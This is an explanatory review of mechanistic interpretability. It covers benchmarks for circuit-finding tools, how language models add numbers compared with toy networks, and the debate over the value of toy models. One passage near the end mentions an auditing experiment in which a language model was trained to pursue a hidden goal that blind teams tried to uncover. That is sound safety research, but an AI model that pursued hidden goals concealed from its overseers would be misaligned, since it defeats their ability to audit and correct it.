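Researchers can test circuit-finding tools against a known answer by building the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP has two main kinds of instruction. One applies a function separately at each position, and Tracr turns it into an MLP. The other averages the values at selected positions, and Tracr turns it into an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.

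One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, an MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the values up to each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. A circuit-finding tool should return exactly that MLP and that head.

Compiled networks are unrealistic in that most of their weights and activations are zero and their variables never share directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The "x" network worked as well with six dimensions as with its original 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each number's target position along a single direction,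 whereas the compiler had used a separate direction for each position. The compiler's labels no longer matched the network, so a tool that correctly found the new encoding would be scored as wrong against those labels. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

Gupta and colleagues built more realistic networks for InterpBench, a set of 86 transformers each trained to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP in an ordinary transformer. During training, they replaced the activations of one assigned part with those from a different input, made the same replacement in the program, and rewarded the network for giving the program's answer. They also replaced activations in the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, the unassigned parts still influenced the answers.

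The resulting weights look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do. When a circuit-finding tool selected which parts to ablate, the remaining accuracy was also closer to that of normally trained networks. But the planted circuits may not explain all of the computation, because setting parts outside them to zero, instead of replacing their activations, sometimes affected the output. Each network also does only one simple task. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because such networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

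In one comparison of circuit-finding tools, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. ACDC intervenes on connections and drops those that matter little, while subnetwork probing learns what to keep by gradient descent. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did badly, but a refined version matched ACDC. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

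Gupta and colleagues suggest that a tool that fails on these small networks won't work on the largest language models. Their explanation of the results weakens this argument. They found that the gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because of how they trained them. Small gradients would handicap gradient-based tools on these networks, but not necessarily on others.

### Do the rankings hold for language models?

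*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares tools on language models such as Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, using four tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part of the benchmark tests whether a tool can find where a model represents a particular variable, by checking whether intervening there changes the output as changing the variable should. A method that learns the location with supervision did best, and SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activations.

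As in the board games, the supervised method won. The result is also worse for SAEs than the board-game scores were, partly because the comparison is different. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with probes and with SAEs on an untrained network, but not with raw activation dimensions, so their scores don't measure how much an SAE improves on the activations it starts from.

The two benchmarks agree only partly on circuits. On language models, the best tools either estimated each connection's importance, often from gradients, or learned which parts to keep. On InterpBench, basic versions of both kinds did worse than ACDC, and only the refined gradient method matched it. The benchmarks also measure different things. Because the circuits in language models aren't known, Mueller and colleagues kept between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and measured how much of the model's preference for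 the right answer remained. They couldn't say what the best possible score would be, so they added an InterpBench-style network where they could check the connections directly.

MIB also leaves open whether a type of SAE that does well on Othello, such as the gated one, does well on text. *SAEBench* (2025), whose leaders had also worked on the board-game measures, scores SAEs on language models with several indirect tests, such as how well a few entries detect a concept and how well an automated system can describe what an entry means. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six of these tests, partly by running them on a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features to check whether the scores rise with an SAE's true quality. The synthetic model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what SAEs assume about real networks. A good result would therefore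 show that a test rewards SAEs for finding such features, but not that language models have them.

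## Whether the same mechanisms appear in language models trained on text

Researchers study toy models mainly to learn about language models. A language model might run the same algorithm as a toy model, or it might share only the kind of representation, such as numbers placed on circles, and compute with it differently. Or only the research methods may carry over, if the probes and interventions practised on toy models also give a correct account of some other mechanism in the language model.

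A probe and a successful edit are enough to show that two networks share a representation. To show that they share an algorithm, researchers have to find the intermediate steps and intervene on them, because networks can process the same representation differently, as the clock and pizza networks for modular addition do. A method developed on small transformers carries over to a language model if its explanation of that model survives tests that could have refuted it.

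Addition is the most direct test because Nanda and colleagues had already published the toy mechanism, so researchers could look for a specific mechanism in language models. This was the clock algorithm, which turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotating. Numbers and sums also occur in ordinary text, whereas in most other cases researchers had to introduce the toy task themselves, by training language models on Othello moves or putting a hidden Markov process in the prompt. However, ordinary sums don't wrap around. In the toy task modulo 113, 60 + 60 is 7, while a language model has to answer 120, so it also has to get the size of the answer right.

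### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Neither number was above 260, so every answer was a single token. The model answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. The researchers also converted the residual stream after each of the model's 48 layers into a prediction. Between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

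The researchers then split the logits that each attention layer and MLP contributed into waves across the possible answers. Only a few short waves stood out, with periods (the distance between peaks) of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also produced strong long waves. For 15 + 93, a long wave raises the scores of all the numbers around 108. A wave of period 10 raises 98, 108 and 118, and a wave of period 2 raises the even numbers. The long wave is too flat to separate 108 from 107, but the short waves can do that, so the long wave only has to rule out 98 and 118.

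Filtering out either type of wave shows where the model uses it. The table gives accuracy after filtering. "Short" means a period of about 10 or less.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was right but the size was wrong. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. The toy network has no such division of labour, since all 56 of its frequencies work equally well and none represents size.

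Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the addition questions alone, from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, used no short waves and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a model pretrained on text, froze them and trained the rest from scratch, it reached 100% from all five random starting points. In this case, the toy setting produced a different and less accurate mechanism than the one in the language model.

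The evidence is weaker for models without fine-tuning. Two of them, GPT-J and Phi-2, showed similar short waves when the prompt included four worked examples. For closed models such as GPT-4, the only evidence is their wrong answers, most of which were off by a multiple of 10. These errors are consistent with a model that combines waves, but forgetting to carry would produce the same errors.

### Why the toy network missed the short waves

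Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained transformers with 300 million parameters on addition from scratch and found that what the models learn depends on how numbers are split into tokens. They used Llama 3's scheme, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits. If the last groups of two long numbers are 730 and 512, the model has to write 242 and carry 1. Each group of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1000, and 1000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. If the numbers and their sum each fit in one token, nothing wraps around, and the training data does not push the model to learn remainders.

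Networks trained on numbers of up to nine digits learned waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 with both training algorithms tested, and linear probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from their embeddings almost perfectly. In networks trained on single-token sums, the waves varied with the training algorithm and the random initialization, and the probes did little better than chance. When the numbers were written in base 15, the networks learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. The network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch in 2024 was also trained only on single-token sums, so the contrast they found has less to do with training on text than with whether the task requires remainders.

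Models trained on text see few sums, so they learn the same periods in a different way. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on 10 billion tokens of web text and tried to read a number's last digit from its embedding. Their scores correspond to about 87% accuracy. This fell to about 36% when they swapped the numbers in each text for those of another text, and to about 10%, which is chance, when they replaced each number with one drawn at random. The model therefore learns a good deal about a number from the words around it.

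The embeddings kept the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 throughout these changes. The spikes also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text. Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder. Suppose a model represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 9 would have a higher average than numbers ending in 1, which is enough for a spike at period 10. But 19, 28 and 37 would all get the value 10, so no probe could recover the last digit. An LSTM they trained on the same text had a larger spike than the transformer, but probes on it did no better than chance.

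Fu and colleagues criticise their own 2024 paper and the work of Nanda and colleagues for inferring structure from spikes. That seems too harsh, because both studies also removed the waves and measured how much performance dropped. The criticism applies better to studies that only compare embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models from different families arrange their number embeddings similarly and have the same dominant frequencies. However, the statistics of text could produce these shared frequencies even if none of the models use them.

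### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, made the strongest claim that the algorithm found in toy models also appears in language models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

They proposed that the activations for a number *a* follow

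helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …],

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a fitted matrix *C*. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and here four circles share the line. The description uses only nine numbers.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J adds using a helix fitted to its activations for numbers. GPT-J was given a sum with the wrong first number, and that number's activations were replaced with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21 on average. Substituting the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, the nine directions along which the activations vary most by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is good evidence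 that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions did better than the helix, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs from layer 19 on turn that helix into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. When they replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves, performance fell by about a quarter.

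In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that produces the helix for the sum from the helices for the two numbers being added. They suppose that the MLPs use trigonometric identities, but this step is what distinguishes a clock from a pizza network, which also starts with numbers on circles and ends with the sum on a circle. The study therefore establishes that language models share a representation with the small transformers, while a shared algorithm remains a plausible guess. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need extra steps to combine them.

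### Many small rules

Four months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models use a bag of heuristics for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This looks like the opposite conclusion about two of the same models.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports patching experiments on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, which accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic prompts it answered correctly. In the later layers, the circuit needed only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%). Many of these neurons follow a recognizable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls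 within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. The researchers wrote the list of rules themselves. They counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule predicted, so a matched neuron may fit its rule only loosely.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on prompts where the rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The researchers also used each prompt's numbers to predict which neurons it should depend on. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important neurons. In Pythia, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

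Nikankin and colleagues found that wrongly answered prompts matched more of the rule neurons on average than correctly answered ones, although the team had expected errors to come from prompts that too few rules cover. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller on the wrongly answered prompts. The team regards the waves that Zhou and colleagues found as only part of the mechanism.

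In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two numbers. They used a sparse replacement for the model's MLPs, similar to the one described earlier for the chess engine Leela, and followed how its features influence one another. The model computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". On another, which works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

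The table feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, the model had to predict the publication year, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The traced circuits are simplified, and the method doesn't explain how the model determines which tokens to attend to.

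### Six months after August

The clock algorithm would best suit sums that wrap round, such as "What month is six months after August?", which is addition modulo 12. Earlier work had found that language models place months and weekdays on circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B finds the answer by moving round the circle of months, and found that it instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

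The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. The researchers used supervised training to find a few directions that carry the answer. At layer 18, they copied the activations along those directions from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered February about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. Copying activations from a question about months into a plain addition prompt made the model output the sum, 14 or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never made it more likely to output a month. Even when the model had answered the question about months wrongly, the copied activations produced the right sum 63% of the time, which means many of its mistakes come from converting the sum to a month.

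The answer 114 makes sense if the model represents sums by waves. Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these repeat every 100, so they have the same values for 14 and 114. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds here because sums of months, days or hours are always small.

The circle of months is present at the month token, but at the last position, where the model computes the sum, a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25. The circle of months played no part in the addition, contrary to what the results from toy networks had suggested. Llama-3.1-8B did surprisingly badly when asked for explicit remainders modulo 7, 12 or 24.

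The model performs modular addition internally, with periods that come from decimal notation. Twenty-eight neurons in the MLP of layer 18 do most of that layer's adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, gives the example of 6 + 8 in its plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. To steer the model by moving its activations to other points on these circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also represent the sum.

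### Whether the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "algorithm" means. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the usual definition, a finite set of rules or operations that turn inputs into outputs. A bag of heuristics meets that definition. They also cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the parts that carry out the procedure. Nikankin and colleagues describe parts, in this case single neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a representation that many neurons read and write. Both descriptions could be true of GPT-J.

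In questions about hours, one neuron that Feucht and colleagues found responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the delay leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would list this as a heuristic. The neuron can also be read as contributing one vector on the period-5 circle, where the vectors of all the period-5 neurons add up to one that points at the right remainder. Networks trained on modular addition look much the same at the level of single neurons, since one neuron in them also gives a poor answer on its own.

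The toy network is distinctive because one short formula generates all its neurons. Whether such a formula exists also separated Othello's legal-move patterns from its rules for colouring discs. Language models meet this criterion only partly. The waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted recovered about three quarters of the performance, and nobody has shown that the rules for ranges such as 150 to 180 are pieces of long waves. The table of last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an alternative to rotation, since it needs a separate entry for each pair of digits. But a tool that describes activations with a few discrete features may also split a smooth rotation into such entries.

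Llama's architecture may help explain the missing trigonometric step. The trigonometric identities need products, and each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. In questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a value that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. In plain addition, however, both values depend on both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues don't show that the products combine as the identities require. GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the step, has no such multiplication in its MLPs.

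There is therefore a strong case that small transformers and language models share a representation, but the case for a shared algorithm holds only for the broad outline, in which a model computes sums separately at several periods and then combines them. The methods have carried over best. Feucht and colleagues used patching and ablation, which toy studies also rely on, to reject the prediction that the toy mechanism suggested.

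### No sudden jump

Language models don't seem to grok when they learn arithmetic. Fu and colleagues tracked a transformer as it trained on text and found that the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the probes rose together smoothly. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, and found that the final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, the rule neurons that would survive to the end accounted for 79% on average of what all the rule neurons contributed, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on a different mechanism earlier in this period. The study doesn't cover the first 23,000 steps, when the model might still have been memorising sums.

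Fu and colleagues saw grokking in one of their networks trained on single-token addition, but another with the same settings never generalised. Both were trained on the same roughly 500,000 sums, about 1,000 times each. Training on web text rarely repeats data that often, and Nanda and colleagues found that a constant supply of new sums removes the delay before generalisation.

### Ordinary code, sparse weights

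Toy models differ from language models in both task and training, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Gao and colleagues helped to do so by training weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all weights are forced to zero, on real Python code. These models learned much smaller circuits than ordinary models trained on the same kind of data. Much of the complexity of an ordinary model's circuits therefore comes from how researchers train it, and simple circuits can form without an artificial task.

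The constraint doesn't make every circuit equally clean. The four main components of the circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues think they could have understood it without knowing the task. For the circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 connections, and smaller parts that they left out of their account have another 1,217. A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type forward. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable, though they had picked all three for their apparent simplicity. Since the training was equally strict throughout, these differences come at least partly from the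 tasks.

To connect the sparse models with ordinary ones, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently has a direction for the type of quote that affects its output, but it may not close strings with the same circuit. The match between the two models also isn't an independent discovery, because the researchers trained the sparse model to imitate the dense one.

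*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse code model can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Sparse models remain small. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability, and they have not managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

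## The argument over how much clean tasks can teach

Language models represent numbers with some of the same waves as toy networks, but Llama-3.1-8B does not add months by moving around a circle, the method those networks would suggest. These mixed results leave plenty of room for a dispute that predates them. Critics of toy models make two complaints that are easy to confuse. They say that the mechanisms in toy models are unrepresentative of those in large ones, and that studying toy models takes up time researchers should spend on large ones.

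Either complaint could be right without the other. A toy model's mechanism might match a language model's exactly and still not be worth the effort, if researchers could have found it directly in the language model. A mechanism that exists in no other network might still help researchers test a tool or train a student.

### Easy mode, and the check that people skip

Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition is the field's best-known toy result, wrote around the start of 2023 that interpreting networks trained on algorithmic tasks was interpretability "on easy mode", because the network is tiny and has a single task whose rules and best solution researchers already know. Nanda recommended such projects mainly for learning interpretability and trying out methods, and was generally less excited about them than about other interpretability work.

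Nanda made an exception for toy models built to explain something puzzling. For these, Nanda recommended finding the simplest set-up in which the puzzle still appears, reverse-engineering the network in as much detail as possible, working out which lessons ought to hold more widely, and then checking those lessons on other networks, including larger ones. The study of grokking followed this plan. Nanda's other example was a 2022 study in which Anthropic used tiny networks to investigate superposition, the idea behind SAEs.

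People often leave out the last step. In a 2023 interview, Nanda complained of detailed research proposals about toy models that never include a check on real language models, which he called "messy and ugly and cursed". His remark fits the earlier advice to treat a toy result as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it elsewhere, though critics can also quote it.

The check matters because researchers probably can't predict which parts of a toy network's method will transfer. Even Nanda, who understood the network best, wrongly guessed that none of the Fourier method would carry over to other problems, because modular addition is "weird". Language models do use waves to add.

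One reader of the interview suggested that toy models may have features that today's language models lack but more advanced systems will acquire. No check on current models can settle whether this is true. Even if it is, it doesn't help researchers choose a toy model, because any feature might appear in a future system.

### Peas and mice

A 2026 essay defends toy problems against reviewers who ask for proof that each result applies to large language models. It compares Boolean formulas, modular arithmetic and small transformers to the peas in which Gregor Mendel discovered the rules of inheritance, and to cancer researcher Judah Folkman's laboratory mice. When a reporter asked Folkman what his success with two new drugs meant, he answered that researchers could probably cure you if you were a mouse with cancer. Drugs based on the same idea now treat millions of people. The essay concludes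 that researchers should first learn what it means to understand a small network, and then ask which principles still hold in larger ones, which fail and which reappear in a different form.

This is a convincing answer to the reviewers, since a result about a small network can be worth publishing in its own right. As an argument that toy models will teach us about large ones, it depends on the two sharing whatever produces the result. Peas and people inherit traits by similar rules because they are distant relatives, and mice are much closer relatives of ours. Toy transformers and language models share an architecture and a training method but not their data, so findings that come from the architecture or training method should transfer best. The limit on how many sequential steps a network can carry out is a good candidate, because it follows from the number of layers. The sines and cosines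 in modular addition come largely from the structure of the task, so there is less reason to expect them in a model doing something else.

The comparison with mouse studies also benefits from hindsight. The essay grants that many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and medicine has clinical trials to find out which. A toy-model study that omits Nanda's last step has no similar test of whether its findings carry over.

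The essay's version of Folkman's answer is that we can probably understand a small network that computes Boolean formulas. The same claim about small networks in general would be optimistic. ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 parameters to its own strict standard, and nobody has a complete account of Othello-GPT.

### Casper's objections

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published the most detailed critique in early 2023. He argued that interpretability research in the AI safety community had produced few tools that engineers would choose to use, and blamed hand-picked examples, toy tasks and methods that do not scale. He praised the modular addition work as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, and did not say that the toy results were wrong.

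One of his objections is that researchers rarely explain why they study one task and not another, so a reader can't tell how many less tidy tasks they tried first. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the choice of networks too. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, left out most of their networks when they compared the clock and the pizza, and Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple.

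Casper's main objection is that toy tasks let researchers avoid the hard part of reverse-engineering a network. Researchers have to come up with a hypothesis about what the network computes and then test it, and Casper thinks testing is the easier half. Coming up with the hypothesis resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a description or a set of examples, which has never scaled to large problems. For a toy task, a person can write the program by hand. But nobody needs a neural network for a task that a person can easily program, so success on such tasks tells us little about tasks that do need one.

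This assumes that whoever can program a task can easily guess how a network does it, but past results count against this. Nanda did not expect the network to use Fourier transforms. Three groups in turn explained how networks combine permutations, and Barez and colleagues use this series of explanations as their standard example of careful reverse-engineering that later work revised.

*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two small networks that Casper trained on secret rules and offered to the community as puzzles. One was an image classifier, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. The people who took on the transformer worked out how it assigned its labels but never found the rule. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they argue that finding it would be intractable because the network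 had not learned it. So even a very small network can differ from the rule used to label its training data, and a correct account of the network may not reveal that rule.

A weaker version of the objection still holds, because researchers often used their knowledge of the task to decide where to look. Nguyen found the waves in the multiplication network by listing the numbers in an order that comes from number theory. The explanations of the permutation networks drew on a century-old theory of groups. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a network should compute when it processes a paragraph of prose.

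### The replies

Several readers replied to Casper on the forums where he published. One wrote that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, and that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that solved real ones. Casper found this plausible but vague. He answered that toy problems are an easier kind of problem, not just smaller ones. He compared toy work to a research programme on automatic program writing, which would not get far by having people write simple search algorithms by hand. He added that toy work should eventually lead to tools that compete with other engineering methods, and that he saw no clear trend towards this after six years of research on circuits.

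Both sides had only a few years of results to argue from. The reader's historical cases are selected for success, since toy problems that led nowhere seldom appear in histories. Casper's six years are a short time for basic research, though perhaps a long one for a field that hopes to influence AI systems already in use.

The argument resumed after the puzzles, when Casper wrote that future challenges and benchmarks should not use toy problems. Another reader objected that this went to the opposite extreme. The reader argued that toy problems are open to people without large budgets, are quick to repeat, and isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can also test a new method on them before committing serious resources to it, and discard the method later if it fails to scale. Casper replied by pointing to his earlier arguments.

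This defence depends on two conditions that the reader did not discuss. Researchers must later test the methods on large models and drop those that fail, and the toy problem must not reject methods that would have worked on a large model. The second condition is doubtful for some tools. Gupta and colleagues noted, for example, that networks with few concepts are not a meaningful test of SAEs.

A third contributor, who trains transformers to follow instructions in spatial tasks, suggested studying models of intermediate complexity. These transformers are messier than the usual toy models. The contributor said that going straight from toy models to language models was like going from viruses to ecosystems.

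### What the time costs

Casper's complaint about priorities could hold even if toy mechanisms were representative. He wrote that exploratory work and toy problems should continue but not take up most of the field's effort. One reason he gave, in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, was that if highly capable AI systems arrive soon, many people need to be working on practical applications now. He also wanted some mixture of engineering and basic science. His position therefore rests partly on a forecast, and someone who expects more time could accept all his criticisms of toy models and still divide the effort differently.

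The argument also depends on what the people doing this work would otherwise do. Many toy projects are exercises. One participant in the forum discussions said that people often took projects from Nanda's list of problems to build their skills, much as students in other sciences spend years on problems that no established researcher would work on. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continues the practice with a new small network to reverse-engineer every month, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. When beginners do these exercises, they don't take experienced researchers' time away from large models.

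For experienced researchers, the value of moving from toy models to large ones depends on how much the work on large models achieves. Barez and colleagues list the diversion of resources as one of the risks of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Their example is training a sparse replacement for a language model with nine billion parameters, which can take thousands of GPU hours, whereas toy models need very little computing time. The same review reports that prompting a model often controls its behaviour better than altering its activations, and that mechanistic tools have not yet clearly helped automated agents that audit models. Moving researchers from toy models to large ones would therefore not by itself produce useful tools.

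In 2023, Casper objected that toy-model research depended on large amounts of expert labour. Language-model agents can now choose and run interpretability experiments with little supervision, so reverse-engineering a small network should take less human time than it did. Tasks with known answers also become more useful, because researchers can use them to check what the agents report.

### Where the field stood in 2025 and 2026

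Nanda, Casper and Chughtai, who had led one of the studies of permutation networks, all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), a long review of the field's unanswered questions. Nanda and Casper may still disagree about toy models, but their views were never as far apart as the forum posts suggest, since Casper wanted exploratory work to continue and Nanda wanted toy results checked on real models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, takes a similar position. It defends the search for deep theories of how models work, and also urges researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to illustrate their methods.

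Barez and colleagues describe two diverging research programmes from 2025. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, and colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers pick tasks on today's models that stand in for future safety problems and use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, argued for an "ambitious" approach aimed at a complete account of how models compute, with loose tests of success at first and stricter ones later.

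Neither programme settles whether toy models are useful, but the pragmatic one makes them harder to justify. If researchers can make a model safer without fully explaining it, a full explanation of a small network needs some other justification. The pragmatic programme does keep one advantage of toy models, a known answer. In one of its exemplary experiments, researchers trained a full-size language model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. The researchers could score the teams exactly, but they did not know how the model pursued the goal. The exercise could therefore test whether a tool finds the right conclusion, but not whether it finds the right circuit.

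The ambitious programme is closer to the work on modular addition. Barez and colleagues say that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and that it is unclear how well they transfer to the most capable models. They see a use for toy models with known mechanisms as part of a shared set of benchmarks, alongside tests of factual recall, reasoning and safety-relevant behaviour. They leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Explanations of a compiled network do, but several descriptions may fit a trained network equally well, as with the clock, pizza and approximate-coset accounts of modular addition.

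### From an Othello board to understanding the world

The conclusions outsiders draw from toy models raise a separate problem. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote in his newsletter that the Othello work supported the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". On that basis, he said that language models understand the world to some extent, but noted that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

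Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, asks how much of this the evidence supports. Wu grants that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, and does not accuse Ng of a fallacy. But Wu argues that using a representation and being able to acquire a new one are different abilities, and that evidence of one does not establish the other.

The argument uses two imaginary systems. Each has the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about which places connect and which route is shortest. Both then receive complete reports of the connections among six places in a different environment. One system draws a new map, but the other keeps the old one because it has no procedure for turning reports into maps. No question about the original map could have revealed this difference.

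Similarly, a perfect score on Othello positions doesn't show that the finished network could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the network's representation of the board, but that is evidence about the training process, which the finished network no longer has. Researchers know how the modular addition network works, so they can credit it with the ability to do sums it never saw in training, but nothing suggests that it could infer a different operation from a few worked examples.

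Wu proves that one ability does not guarantee the other, but does not show how often the two occur together in real networks. Wu also accepts that other evidence could make the stronger claim the best explanation. Balcells and colleagues provide some evidence of that kind, since their language models learned to predict unfamiliar processes from the prompt alone. The Othello work could not replace these experiments on language models.

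Wu may also be a little generous to Othello-GPT. In the map example, the search procedure is provably correct, so its answers can be trusted even on questions nobody has asked. Researchers know of no such procedure in Othello-GPT, which seems to fill in the board using many partly reliable rules. They trust it on new positions mostly because they have tested it on many of them.

Ng's sentence also generalizes from one kind of system to another. Othello-GPT has the architecture of a language model but was never trained on text, and it uses 25 million parameters for a single board game. It shows that training a transformer to predict sequences can produce a model of the process that generates them. Researchers have to study language models themselves to find out whether this also happens with ordinary text, and for which parts of the world.
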